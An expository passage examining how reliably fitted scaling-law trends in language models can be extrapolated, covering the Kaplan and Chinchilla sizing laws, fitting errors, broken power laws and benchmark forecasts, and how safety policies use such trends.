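# How much weight safety arguments should place on extrapolated trends in machine learning

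## Fitted trends and the safety arguments that use them

In machine learning, programs acquire abilities from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many quantities in the field change in regular ways. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, predict text better as developers give them more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more text and more computing. The computing used for the largest models has also grown at a nearly steady rate for years. To summarise such patterns, researchers choose a type of equation and adjust its constants until its curve passes close to the measurements. They often extend this fitted curve past the last measurement. A pattern found this way is called an empirical regularity, whether or not anyone can explain it.

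The best-known examples are scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, cautions against reading too much into the word "law". The regularities hold within a family of comparable experiments, where the model design, data mix, training method and testing stay much the same. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the relation between computing and performance has held across a millionfold range of model sizes, and many developers and investors plan around it, but it may break down beyond the levels of computing or data tried so far.

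A safety argument is a reasoned claim, supported by evidence, that a system or a course of development carries acceptable risk, or that it does not. Often the system does not exist yet and cannot be tested, so past trends are among the few kinds of evidence available. *Scaling*, a section of a textbook on AI safety, argues that if capabilities advance mainly through scale, developers can foresee capability levels and prepare safety measures for them. In practice, this depends on how well the trends hold beyond the data they were fitted to.

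### Loss, compute and two kinds of straight line

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model reads text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining loss is the model's average error at this task over many tokens. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that in fact came next. The error is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth, and zero if the model was certain of the right answer. Pretraining loss is also called cross-entropy loss and, in some papers, log-perplexity.

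Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an early and influential study from OpenAI, estimates it at about six FLOP per parameter per token. Two of these are used to compute the prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

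A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^b. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that, when model size and data were well balanced, loss followed a power law in compute with an exponent of about −0.050. Increasing compute tenfold from any starting point therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Their equation gives the following values, with compute in petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP).

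| Compute | Loss | Logarithm of compute | Logarithm of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 0 | 0.425 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 2 | 0.325 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 3 | 0.275 |

On ordinary axes these points form a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, where each factor of ten takes up the same distance, they fall on a straight line that drops 0.05 for every step of 1 to the right. The slope of the line is the exponent, and with a slope this shallow, progress requires large increases in compute. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026), halving the error in a power law takes an increase by a factor of 2^(1/α), where α is the size of the exponent. For an exponent of 0.05 that is 2^20, or about a million times the compute. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a more useful product. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although its technical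 gains were in line with scaling laws, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Exponential growth also gives a straight line, but on a plot where only one axis is logarithmic. Such a trend is called log-linear. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. If a run takes 1 unit of compute in the first year, runs in the next four years take 5, 25, 125 and 625. The logarithms of these five numbers are 0, 0.7, 1.4, 2.1 and 2.8, which rise in a straight line when plotted against the year. Compute here grows by a fixed factor each year, whereas in the power law, loss changes by a fixed factor each time compute multiplies by ten.

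### Functional form and fitted range

The functional form of a fit is the type of equation an analyst chooses, such as a power law, an exponential or an S-curve. Measurements alone rarely settle the choice. In the table above, loss falls by 0.29, then 0.26, then 0.23 with each tenfold increase in compute. An analyst with slightly noisy data could mistake these steps for equal ones and fit a log-linear trend. Within the table, a log-linear trend through the top two rows always differs from the power law by less than 0.1. At a billion petaflop/s-days, the power law predicts a loss of 0.94, while the log-linear trend predicts a loss close to zero. With ten times more compute, the log-linear trend predicts a loss below zero, which is impossible.

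The pure power law cannot hold forever either, because its loss approaches zero while real text always remains partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end of their data but acknowledged that performance must level off eventually. A common fix is to add a floor to the power law, which Zhao writes as L = L∞ + A·C^−α, where C is compute and L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute is used. Zhao and Ren describe the straight stretch as the middle of a longer curve, with a plateau on the left, where the model has seen too little data to do better than guess, and the floor on the right.

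The fitted range of a trend is the span of input values in the data used to fit it. For Kaplan and colleagues, it was eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in parameters and a little over two in data. Because each input has its own range, a planned model can be inside one and outside another. For example, a model with a billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of text would be inside their range for parameters but outside their range for data.

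Interpolation estimates a value inside the fitted range, where measurements on both sides limit the error, while extrapolation estimates a value outside that range. Zhao and Ren show that uncertainty about the exponent widens a forecast's error range as the logarithmic distance from the last run grows. Suppose an analyst fits an exponent of 0.050 when the true one is 0.045. At ten times the compute of the last run, the forecast loss is about 1 percent too low. At a million times, it is about 7 percent too low, and reaching the forecast loss would take more than four times as much compute as predicted.

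Even this arithmetic assumes that the power law continues. An error band computed from the fit alone does not account for a trend break, meaning a lasting change in the slope or shape of a trend. Zhao recommends fitting the curve to smaller runs and checking it against larger, held-out runs. This does test the trend, but only up to the size of the largest completed run.

### Scale and calendar time

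The curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted predicts the loss a larger model would reach if trained, regardless of when that happens. Epoch AI's growth rate describes how quickly developers have increased compute from year to year. If loss follows compute with an exponent of −0.050 and compute grows fivefold a year, then loss is multiplied each year by 5^−0.05, or about 0.92. Plotted against the date, loss follows a log-linear trend, but only because compute is growing. If compute doubled each year instead, the yearly factor would be about 0.97, while the relationship between loss and compute would be unchanged.

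A trend over calendar time therefore depends on whatever keeps the inputs growing. Epoch AI names three sources of the growth in training compute: more chips working in parallel, longer training runs and better chips. Spending has to grow too, and the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, and that its spending grew about fourfold a year. Three more years at that pace would raise annual spending from roughly $40 billion to $2.6 trillion. The growth rate of inputs also changes. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

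One of these inputs, the length of training runs, may soon stop growing. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months are probably uneconomical, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If the trend continues, runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so that growth could slow once runs stop lengthening, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

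Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon of AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. In their model, it depends on training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms, which come from experiments that also use compute. Horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Given the model, this implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving one halves the other. Under OpenAI's spending projections, the horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The horizon roughly followed a power law in compute over about four orders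 of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They call this evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive. The forecast also assumes that compute, rather than labour, limits research on algorithms. If AI systems took over that research and sped it up, the horizon could grow faster than the model predicts.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so that equal values should give equal capability. A developer that triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms has scaled up ninefold. The measure is convenient for safety policies because it puts two sources of progress on one scale, but the multiplier for algorithms is less reliable than it looks. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind most present language models, with the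 older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gain from a single invention therefore grew with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that rising compute may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms, more than a steady flow of new ideas does. The measured rate also depends on the baseline, so the same series of models can show exponential progress against one older algorithm and none against another.

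### Four uses of a trend

Safety arguments use extrapolated trends in four ways. The simplest is to warn that danger may arrive by a certain date. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if exponential progress continues, which he calls "not certain", AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. A slowdown would make such a warning premature.

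A reassurance is the opposite claim, that danger cannot arrive before a certain date, and an acceleration in the trend would falsify it. In November 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed OpenAI's further development of models like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged that if trends held, this work would pose little risk over the next six months of runaway automation of AI research or of AI systems sustaining themselves outside human control. METR added that it could not rule out significant trend breaks.

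Developers who test their models at intervals need a margin large enough that a model that passes one test cannot become dangerous before the next. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which later versions have replaced, required a new round of full testing once a model showed a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of other improvements had accumulated. The argument for such a schedule uses the trend as an upper bound on how fast capabilities can grow between tests.

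A trigger is a measured value or rate that sets off safeguards when it is reached. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for stronger protections if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and the automation of research is a plausible cause. At that pace, a year that would normally bring a ninefold rise in effective compute would bring roughly an 81-fold rise. Laws also use triggers when they impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute. A trigger need not name a date, but whoever sets it relies on a past pattern to decide which quantity tracks the danger and what level or pace counts as normal.

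The same fitted curve can support a warning, a reassurance, a margin or a trigger. One analyst may use the fivefold yearly growth of training compute to predict when a model of a given size will appear, and another to argue that no such model will appear sooner. A company may use it to decide how far apart to space its tests, and a legislature to choose the level at which a rule takes effect. These uses rely on the same data but can fail in different ways. What must a fitted curve have shown, over what range and against what tests, before it can support each of them?

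## The laws for sizing language models: how functional form and range change a forecast

A developer with a fixed amount of computing can train a large model on a modest amount of text or a smaller model on much more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues used scaling laws to recommend how to choose, and companies built very large models in line with their answer. In 2022 a team at the AI company DeepMind fitted curves to the same kind of measurements, reached a different answer and tested it with an expensive training run. Later researchers worked out most of the reasons for the disagreement, so the case shows in unusual detail how a curve that fits its data well can still forecast badly.

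### The 2020 answer: mostly bigger models

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted one power law to each input, for cases where the other inputs were not holding the model back. With N for parameters, D for tokens and C for compute in petaflop/s-days, the three laws are:

- L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
- L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
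- L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

None of the three has a floor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95.

Kaplan and colleagues also fitted an equation for how the loss falls during training, to work out how to divide compute between model size and training. The equation adds two terms, one that shrinks as the number of parameters grows, with an exponent of 0.077, and one that shrinks as the number of training steps grows, with an exponent of 0.76. Each step adjusts all the parameters once. Doubling the steps cuts the second term by about 41 percent, while doubling the parameters cuts the first by only 5 percent. After a fairly short run, nearly all the remaining loss therefore comes from the size of the model, and extra compute lowers the loss more when it is used to add parameters than to add steps.

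For each compute budget, one model size gives the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that this best size grew as compute to the power 0.73, while the amount of training data grew as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore build a model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that big models may be more important than big data.

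"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also noted that its laws could not all hold at large scale. If data grows as slowly with compute as the paper recommended, the data law allows loss to fall only as compute to the power −0.03, while the compute law has it falling as compute to the power −0.05. At some point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The paper put this point near 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way, and predicted that its laws would fail there or earlier. It added that without a theory it was hard to say when the laws could be trusted.

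Developers reached that region quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens. Training Gopher took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, about two thirds of the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues had placed the crossing.

### The 2022 answer and the Chinchilla test

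Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best size in three ways:

- They looked up which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute and traced how the size of the winner grew. The exponent was 0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each. Plotted against size, the loss formed a valley whose lowest point marked the best size. The exponent was 0.49.
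- They fitted an equation to all the final losses. The exponent was 0.46.

The equation was

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

A model's loss is the floor of 1.69 plus the loss from having too few parameters and the loss from training on too little text.

The best model size depends on the two exponents, α (0.34) and β (0.28). Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes compute C of about 6ND, so at a fixed budget a larger N requires a smaller D. At the lowest loss, a small shift between the two no longer helps, which makes N^α proportional to D^β. Replacing D with C/(6N) gives a best size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, and parameters and tokens should grow in proportion.

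The equation implies that Gopher had too many parameters and too little training text for its compute. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, over four times as much text and about the same compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
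| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The test confirmed that making Gopher larger would have improved it very little, while training it on more data would have improved it a good deal. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every subset of a large test collection. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0 percent for Gopher. Competitive forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023, more than a year later. A safety rule that measured danger by parameter count would have rated Chinchilla far less dangerous than Gopher.

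Chinchilla is better evidence about extrapolation than most. Gopher's compute budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets, and Hoffmann and colleagues chose Chinchilla's size before they trained it. But some of Chinchilla's advantage came from a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only two comparable runs at that scale, and none between it and the nine budgets. They found that the trend in the best model size bends away from a straight line at high compute, so their law may overestimate the best size for very large budgets.

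The two laws give much closer recommendations within the range of ordinary experiments. At 10^21 FLOP, the 2020 law recommends 4.68 billion parameters and the 2022 law 2.86 billion, a ratio of 1.6. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model near each size, and the smaller one did better. At Gopher's budget, which is 576 times larger, the 2020 law recommends about 485 billion parameters and the 2022 law 67 billion, a ratio of about seven.

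### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise the rate briefly at the start of a run and then lower it gradually, and a model does best if the rate finishes falling as the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for nearly all their models, and used the loss at earlier points as an estimate for shorter runs. Those estimates were too high because the rate had not finished falling. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed to model size, since many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million.

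A second explanation concerns how to count parameters. Every language model has an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of N because models of different depths then fell onto a single clean trend. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed how this changes the exponent. In their model, the table grows only as the cube root of the other parameters, so it holds most of the parameters in small models and a negligible share in large ones. In a very small model, the total is therefore roughly proportional to the cube root of the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues counted. A loss term that falls as the total to the power −0.34 then appears to fall as the counted part to the power −0.113. Replacing α with 0.113 in β/(α+β) gives 0.28/0.393, or 0.71.

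Pearce and Song tested the argument by using the 2022 loss equation to simulate training curves for 20 models in the 2020 size range, counting parameters as the 2020 paper did. The resulting exponents were close to 0.73. The same law can therefore produce either exponent, depending on the range of model sizes and how parameters are counted. The 2020 counting method made the trend cleaner, but it also helped produce the exponent that failed.

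Porian and colleagues (2024) studied the question with real training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first copied the 2020 set-up and got an exponent close to 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues found before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text per step). Then they changed one thing at a time in the set-up.

| Set-up | Exponent for best size |
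|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 set-up | about 0.88 |
| Compute of the model's last layer counted | 0.70 |
| Warm-up also corrected | 0.60 |
| Optimiser also tuned, no learning-rate decay | 0.52 |

The warm-up in the 2020 runs lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. By the 2022 law, a model with 50 million parameters needs only about a billion tokens in total, so it would have finished training before the warm-up ended. As the last row of the table shows, Porian and colleagues reached an exponent near 0.5 without lowering the learning rate. This counts against the explanation that Hoffmann and colleagues favoured, because a badly matched decay schedule isn't needed to account for the gap. The causes Porian and colleagues identified all raise the loss most in small models, which changes the slope of the fitted line.

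Loss fell smoothly as models grew in both sets of experiments, and Hoffmann and colleagues obtained similar exponents for the best model size on web text (0.50) and computer code (0.53). But the 2020 work's exponent of 0.73, which companies would use to decide how to spend their money, did not hold.

The forecast of loss held up and the recommended model size did not, partly because loss barely depends on size near the best size. By the 2020 equations, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. A forecast of loss can therefore be nearly right even if the recommended size is wrong, but a small bias in the measured losses can greatly change the estimate of the best size.

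Even with the correct exponent, a sizing law gives only the model size that minimises loss for a fixed training budget. The 2022 law puts this optimum at about 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, so a developer that expects heavy use has a reason to train a smaller model on more text. A forecaster who uses the law to infer a future model's size from its compute has to assume that developers will keep minimising training loss alone.

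### The error bars on the 2022 law

Hoffmann and colleagues' third estimate, from the fitted equation, had an 80 percent interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the equation in *Chinchilla Scaling* and found this interval implausibly narrow. They estimated a standard error of 0.018, which gives an interval about 0.05 wide, some 50 times the published width. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the published precision would have required more than half a million training runs, and the fit used about 240.

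The interval was too narrow because of a fault in the fitting procedure. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it by refitting the equation to many random samples of their data and measuring how much the answer varied. Their software stopped each refit too early, so the answers stayed close to the starting point and varied far less than they should have.

A later check recovered the data from the published figure. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports an interval about 0.045 wide and a central value of about 0.50, compared with 0.46 in the original fit. It also notes that the original team acknowledged the problem. An exponent of 0.50 requires α and β to be about equal, so the published values of 0.34 and 0.28 cannot be right. The correction discredits the stated precision, but it strengthens the main finding of the 2022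 work by bringing the third method into line with the other two.

Differences of this size matter more the further a fit is extrapolated. For a model with 400 million parameters, the recommended number of training tokens is 8.0 billion under the first method of Hoffmann and colleagues and 9.2 billion under the third. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the figures are 216 trillion and 1,426 trillion. A safety analyst who relied on the narrow interval would not have known that two fits from the same laboratory differed more than sixfold at that size.

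### One set of data, three curves

Wrong exponents and narrow intervals are faults in measuring and fitting. A forecast can also fail on perfect measurements if the analyst chooses the wrong functional form. Suppose that some quantity follows the rule

y = 1.7 + 1.3·x^(−0.15)

and that an analyst has exact data for x from 1 to 1,000. The constants resemble those of the 2022 law, which has a floor of 1.69 and in which, if the developer divides compute in the best way, the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.15.

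The analyst doesn't know about the floor and draws a pure power law, y = 3·x^(−0.047), through the two end points. Its exponent is very close to the −0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute. A more careful analyst includes a floor but guesses 1.5 instead of 1.7, and fits the curve through the same two points.

| x | True value | Pure power law | Power law with floor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
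| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 32 | 2.47 | 2.55 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| 10,000 | 2.03 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| 100,000 | 1.93 | 1.74 | 1.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.86 | 1.56 | 1.79 |

Within the range of the data, the pure power law is never more than about 3 percent off. Moving the whole line down slightly would halve that error, to a loss difference of about 0.04 at most. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing only a run's random starting point changes its loss by about 0.02. With real measurements from few runs, the curve could easily be mistaken for a straight line.

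The error grows quickly outside the range of the data. At x = 1,000,000, the pure power law predicts 1.56, while the true value is 1.86. The prediction is below the floor of 1.7, which the true value never reaches, however large x gets. The power law crosses that floor at around x = 160,000.

The curve with the wrong floor is more troubling because its largest error within the data is about 0.02, the same as the random variation between runs, so almost no one would reject it. Yet it is 0.07 too low at a million and will eventually be 0.2 too low. Data that lie well above a floor contain little information about where the floor is. For the same reason, the lack of flattening in the 2020 data was weak evidence about what would happen at larger scales.

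### How error grows with distance

Even with the right functional form, a small error in the exponent causes a larger forecast error the further the trend is extrapolated. Suppose the best model size grows as C^a, where C is compute, and an analyst's estimate of a is off by δ. If the forecast extrapolates to k times as much compute, it will be wrong by a factor of k^δ, and each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies that factor by 10^δ.

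The next table applies this to three values of δ. The first is half the width of the interval that Hoffmann and colleagues published, and the second is half the width of the one that Besiroglu and colleagues found. The third is the difference between the 2020 exponent, 0.73, and the 2022 exponent, 0.50.

| Extrapolation in compute | δ = 0.0005 | δ = 0.023 | δ = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 1.7-fold |
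| 1,000 times | 0.3 percent | 17 percent | 4.9-fold |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.7 percent | 37 percent | 24-fold |

The middle column describes statistical error, which more runs would reduce. The right-hand column describes error from decisions about counting and tuning, which more runs under the 2020 set-up would not have reduced. An interval calculated from the scatter of the points covers only the statistical error. The floor adds further uncertainty. Zhao and Ren note that errors in the floor, the exponent and the multiplier are linked, so they can offset one another and the fitted curve will still pass through the data.

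Many published forecasts give no range. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), most methods for fitting scaling laws produce a single best curve, even though extrapolation is inherently uncertain.

### Curves with breaks

Some trends do not follow one power law, with or without a floor. In a pattern called double descent, error falls as scale grows, then rises, then falls again. On some arithmetic tasks, performance hardly changes over a long stretch and then improves sharply. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a form that can take these shapes. It consists of straight segments on logarithmic axes, joined by smooth bends. With one bend and no floor it can be written

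y = b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here d is the position of the break and f controls how gradual it is. When x is far below d, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the slope is −c₀. When x is far above d, the slope is −(c₀ + c₁). Each further break adds three constants. Caballero and colleagues found that, on a wide range of tasks, this form extrapolated considerably better than the alternatives they tried.

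Its successor, from *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), lets parameters, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate vary together. Caballero and colleagues fitted several functional forms to part of each dataset and tested them on held-out points. The new form had the lowest error on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the 2022 loss data, its typical error was about 0.4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for Hoffmann and colleagues' equation.

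Three of the rival forms were simplified versions of the new one. With enough breaks, they can approximate all the same shapes, yet they extrapolated worse on most tasks, so flexibility alone does not explain the result. The new form differs in having more built-in rules about how curves should behave near their limits. For example, if data is the scarce input, the lowest reachable loss must depend on data alone.

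Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, ran a similar comparison with a different outcome for broken power laws. For each of nine collections of experiments, they held out the runs with the most compute in one test and the runs with the most data in another. The equation they propose keeps the loss between a floor and the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and it includes a term for overfitting, in which a model memorises a small dataset instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. It had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests. On the 2022 data with the highest-compute runs held out, its typical error was 0.8 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the plain 2022 equation and 6.7 percent for the more flexible broken power law.

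The two comparisons conflict less than they appear to, because Bryant and Liu gave the broken power law a single combined measure of scale, whereas the 2026 version treats each input separately. But neither paper tested the other's form, and in both, the winning form was the one the paper proposed. The modest conclusion is that held-out tests can expose a bad form, and that an analyst should not assume a more flexible curve will forecast better. Bryant and Liu add that a developer has to refit the curve if it changes its training recipe.

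None of these forms can reveal a break that lies far beyond the data. Suppose a trend's slope doubles from −0.05 to −0.10 at x = 100,000, with f = 0.5, and the data end at x = 1,000. There, the break changes y by only about 0.0003 percent, so curves with the break, without it, or with a break in the opposite direction fit the measurements equally well. By x = 10,000,000, the true value is 21 percent below the unbroken line. A form that allows a break can describe one after it appears, but the earlier data are not enough to estimate the constants needed to predict it.

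Caballero and colleagues tested this limit in their 2026 paper. They trained small networks to tell whether the number of ones in four particular positions, out of 40, was odd or even. On this task a network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred steps and then improves. Their functional form predicted the improvement from earlier data, so a break can leave traces before it becomes obvious. But each data point was an average over more than 100 training runs. Even when they removed the noise by simulating data from the fitted curve, the fit extrapolated past a break only if the data came close enough to it. A company that trains its largest model once cannot average away the noise, and it may not know whether its data come close enough to a break.

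### Whether small experiments can stand in for large ones

Most of the errors in the 2020 law came from small models, and many researchers concluded that models below about 100 million parameters can't be used to predict the performance of larger ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they can, provided that researchers tune each small model thoroughly. Its scaling laws were fitted to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked at 67 and 134 million, and they held when tested at 268 million.

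The law predicted the larger models accurately only when 256 combinations of settings were tried per model size. With 4 combinations, no law was visible, and with 16 the points were too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. Small models are harder to tune because fewer combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

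This fits Porian and colleagues' finding that tuning the optimiser was the step that brought their exponent near 0.5. It is harder to reconcile with the emphasis on counting parameters, since Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting and got a reasonable law from each. The two findings may be compatible, because Lourie and colleagues judged a law by how well it predicted loss, and a law can predict loss well but estimate the best model size poorly.

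The approach takes little compute, since one run with a billion parameters uses about as much as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. But the successful forecasts reached only about eight times the largest fitted size, or roughly 60 times the compute. When Lourie and colleagues drew separate samples of 128 runs and extended each fitted curve much further, the curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, because the samples gave very different floors.

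Lourie and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they compared two transformer designs. Transformers contain layers that keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and these can go before each processing block ("pre-norm") or after it ("post-norm"). The team fitted laws for both designs at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. They tried a separate floor for each design and then a shared floor, and both versions predicted the held-out models about equally well. Pre-norm was better over the sizes they trained. With separate floors, however, the fitted curves cross at some larger size and post-norm becomes better, while with a shared floor pre-norm stays ahead. The team recommended pre-norm, partly because post-norm was harder to tune and partly because they trusted the curves most near the data.

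## From loss to skills: forecasts of benchmark performance

The laws of 2020 and 2022 forecast pretraining loss, but a safety argument usually concerns a skill, such as finding flaws in software or planning a laboratory procedure. Only a few of the tokens that count towards the loss may depend on that skill, so the loss can fall smoothly while individual skills improve in bursts, stay flat or decline. Researchers measure skills with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and have tried for years to forecast a large model's benchmark scores from the results of smaller models.

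### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on some of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a power law with a floor, as in the Chinchilla work, to runs that used at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was accurate, and it extrapolated much further than the Chinchilla test, which extrapolated about 190-fold.

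OpenAI also forecast a skill. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which a model writes short Python functions, and the pass rate is the share of its attempts that work. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted the relation

−mean[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k)

where C is compute and α and k are positive constants. It registered its predictions before training ended. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good. The main miss was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

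The method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI supposed that the relation also holds for the hardest problems, but could not check. This is a serious gap for safety, because small models often do not show the most concerning skills at all.

The forecast quantity, the mean logarithm of the pass rate, also differs from an ordinary test score. If one model solves each of two problems in 10 percent of its attempts, and another always solves the first but solves the second in only 1 percent of attempts, the two models have the same mean logarithm but average pass rates of 10 percent and 50.5 percent. Outsiders also could not repeat the forecast, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

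### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A year earlier, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) had collected dozens of skills that small models lacked and large ones had. They called these skills emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing on the MMLU exam questions, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better.

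A flat trend can mislead, as results on the Word in Context test show. In this test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design, using about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. A forecast from the flat scores that such models could not learn the task would have failed within about a tenfold increase in compute.

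In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) traced many of these jumps to the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and earns a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Steps right out of ten, on average | Whole answer right |
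|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.1 percent |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8.0 | 11 percent |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 9.0 | 35 percent |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 9.7 | 74 percent |

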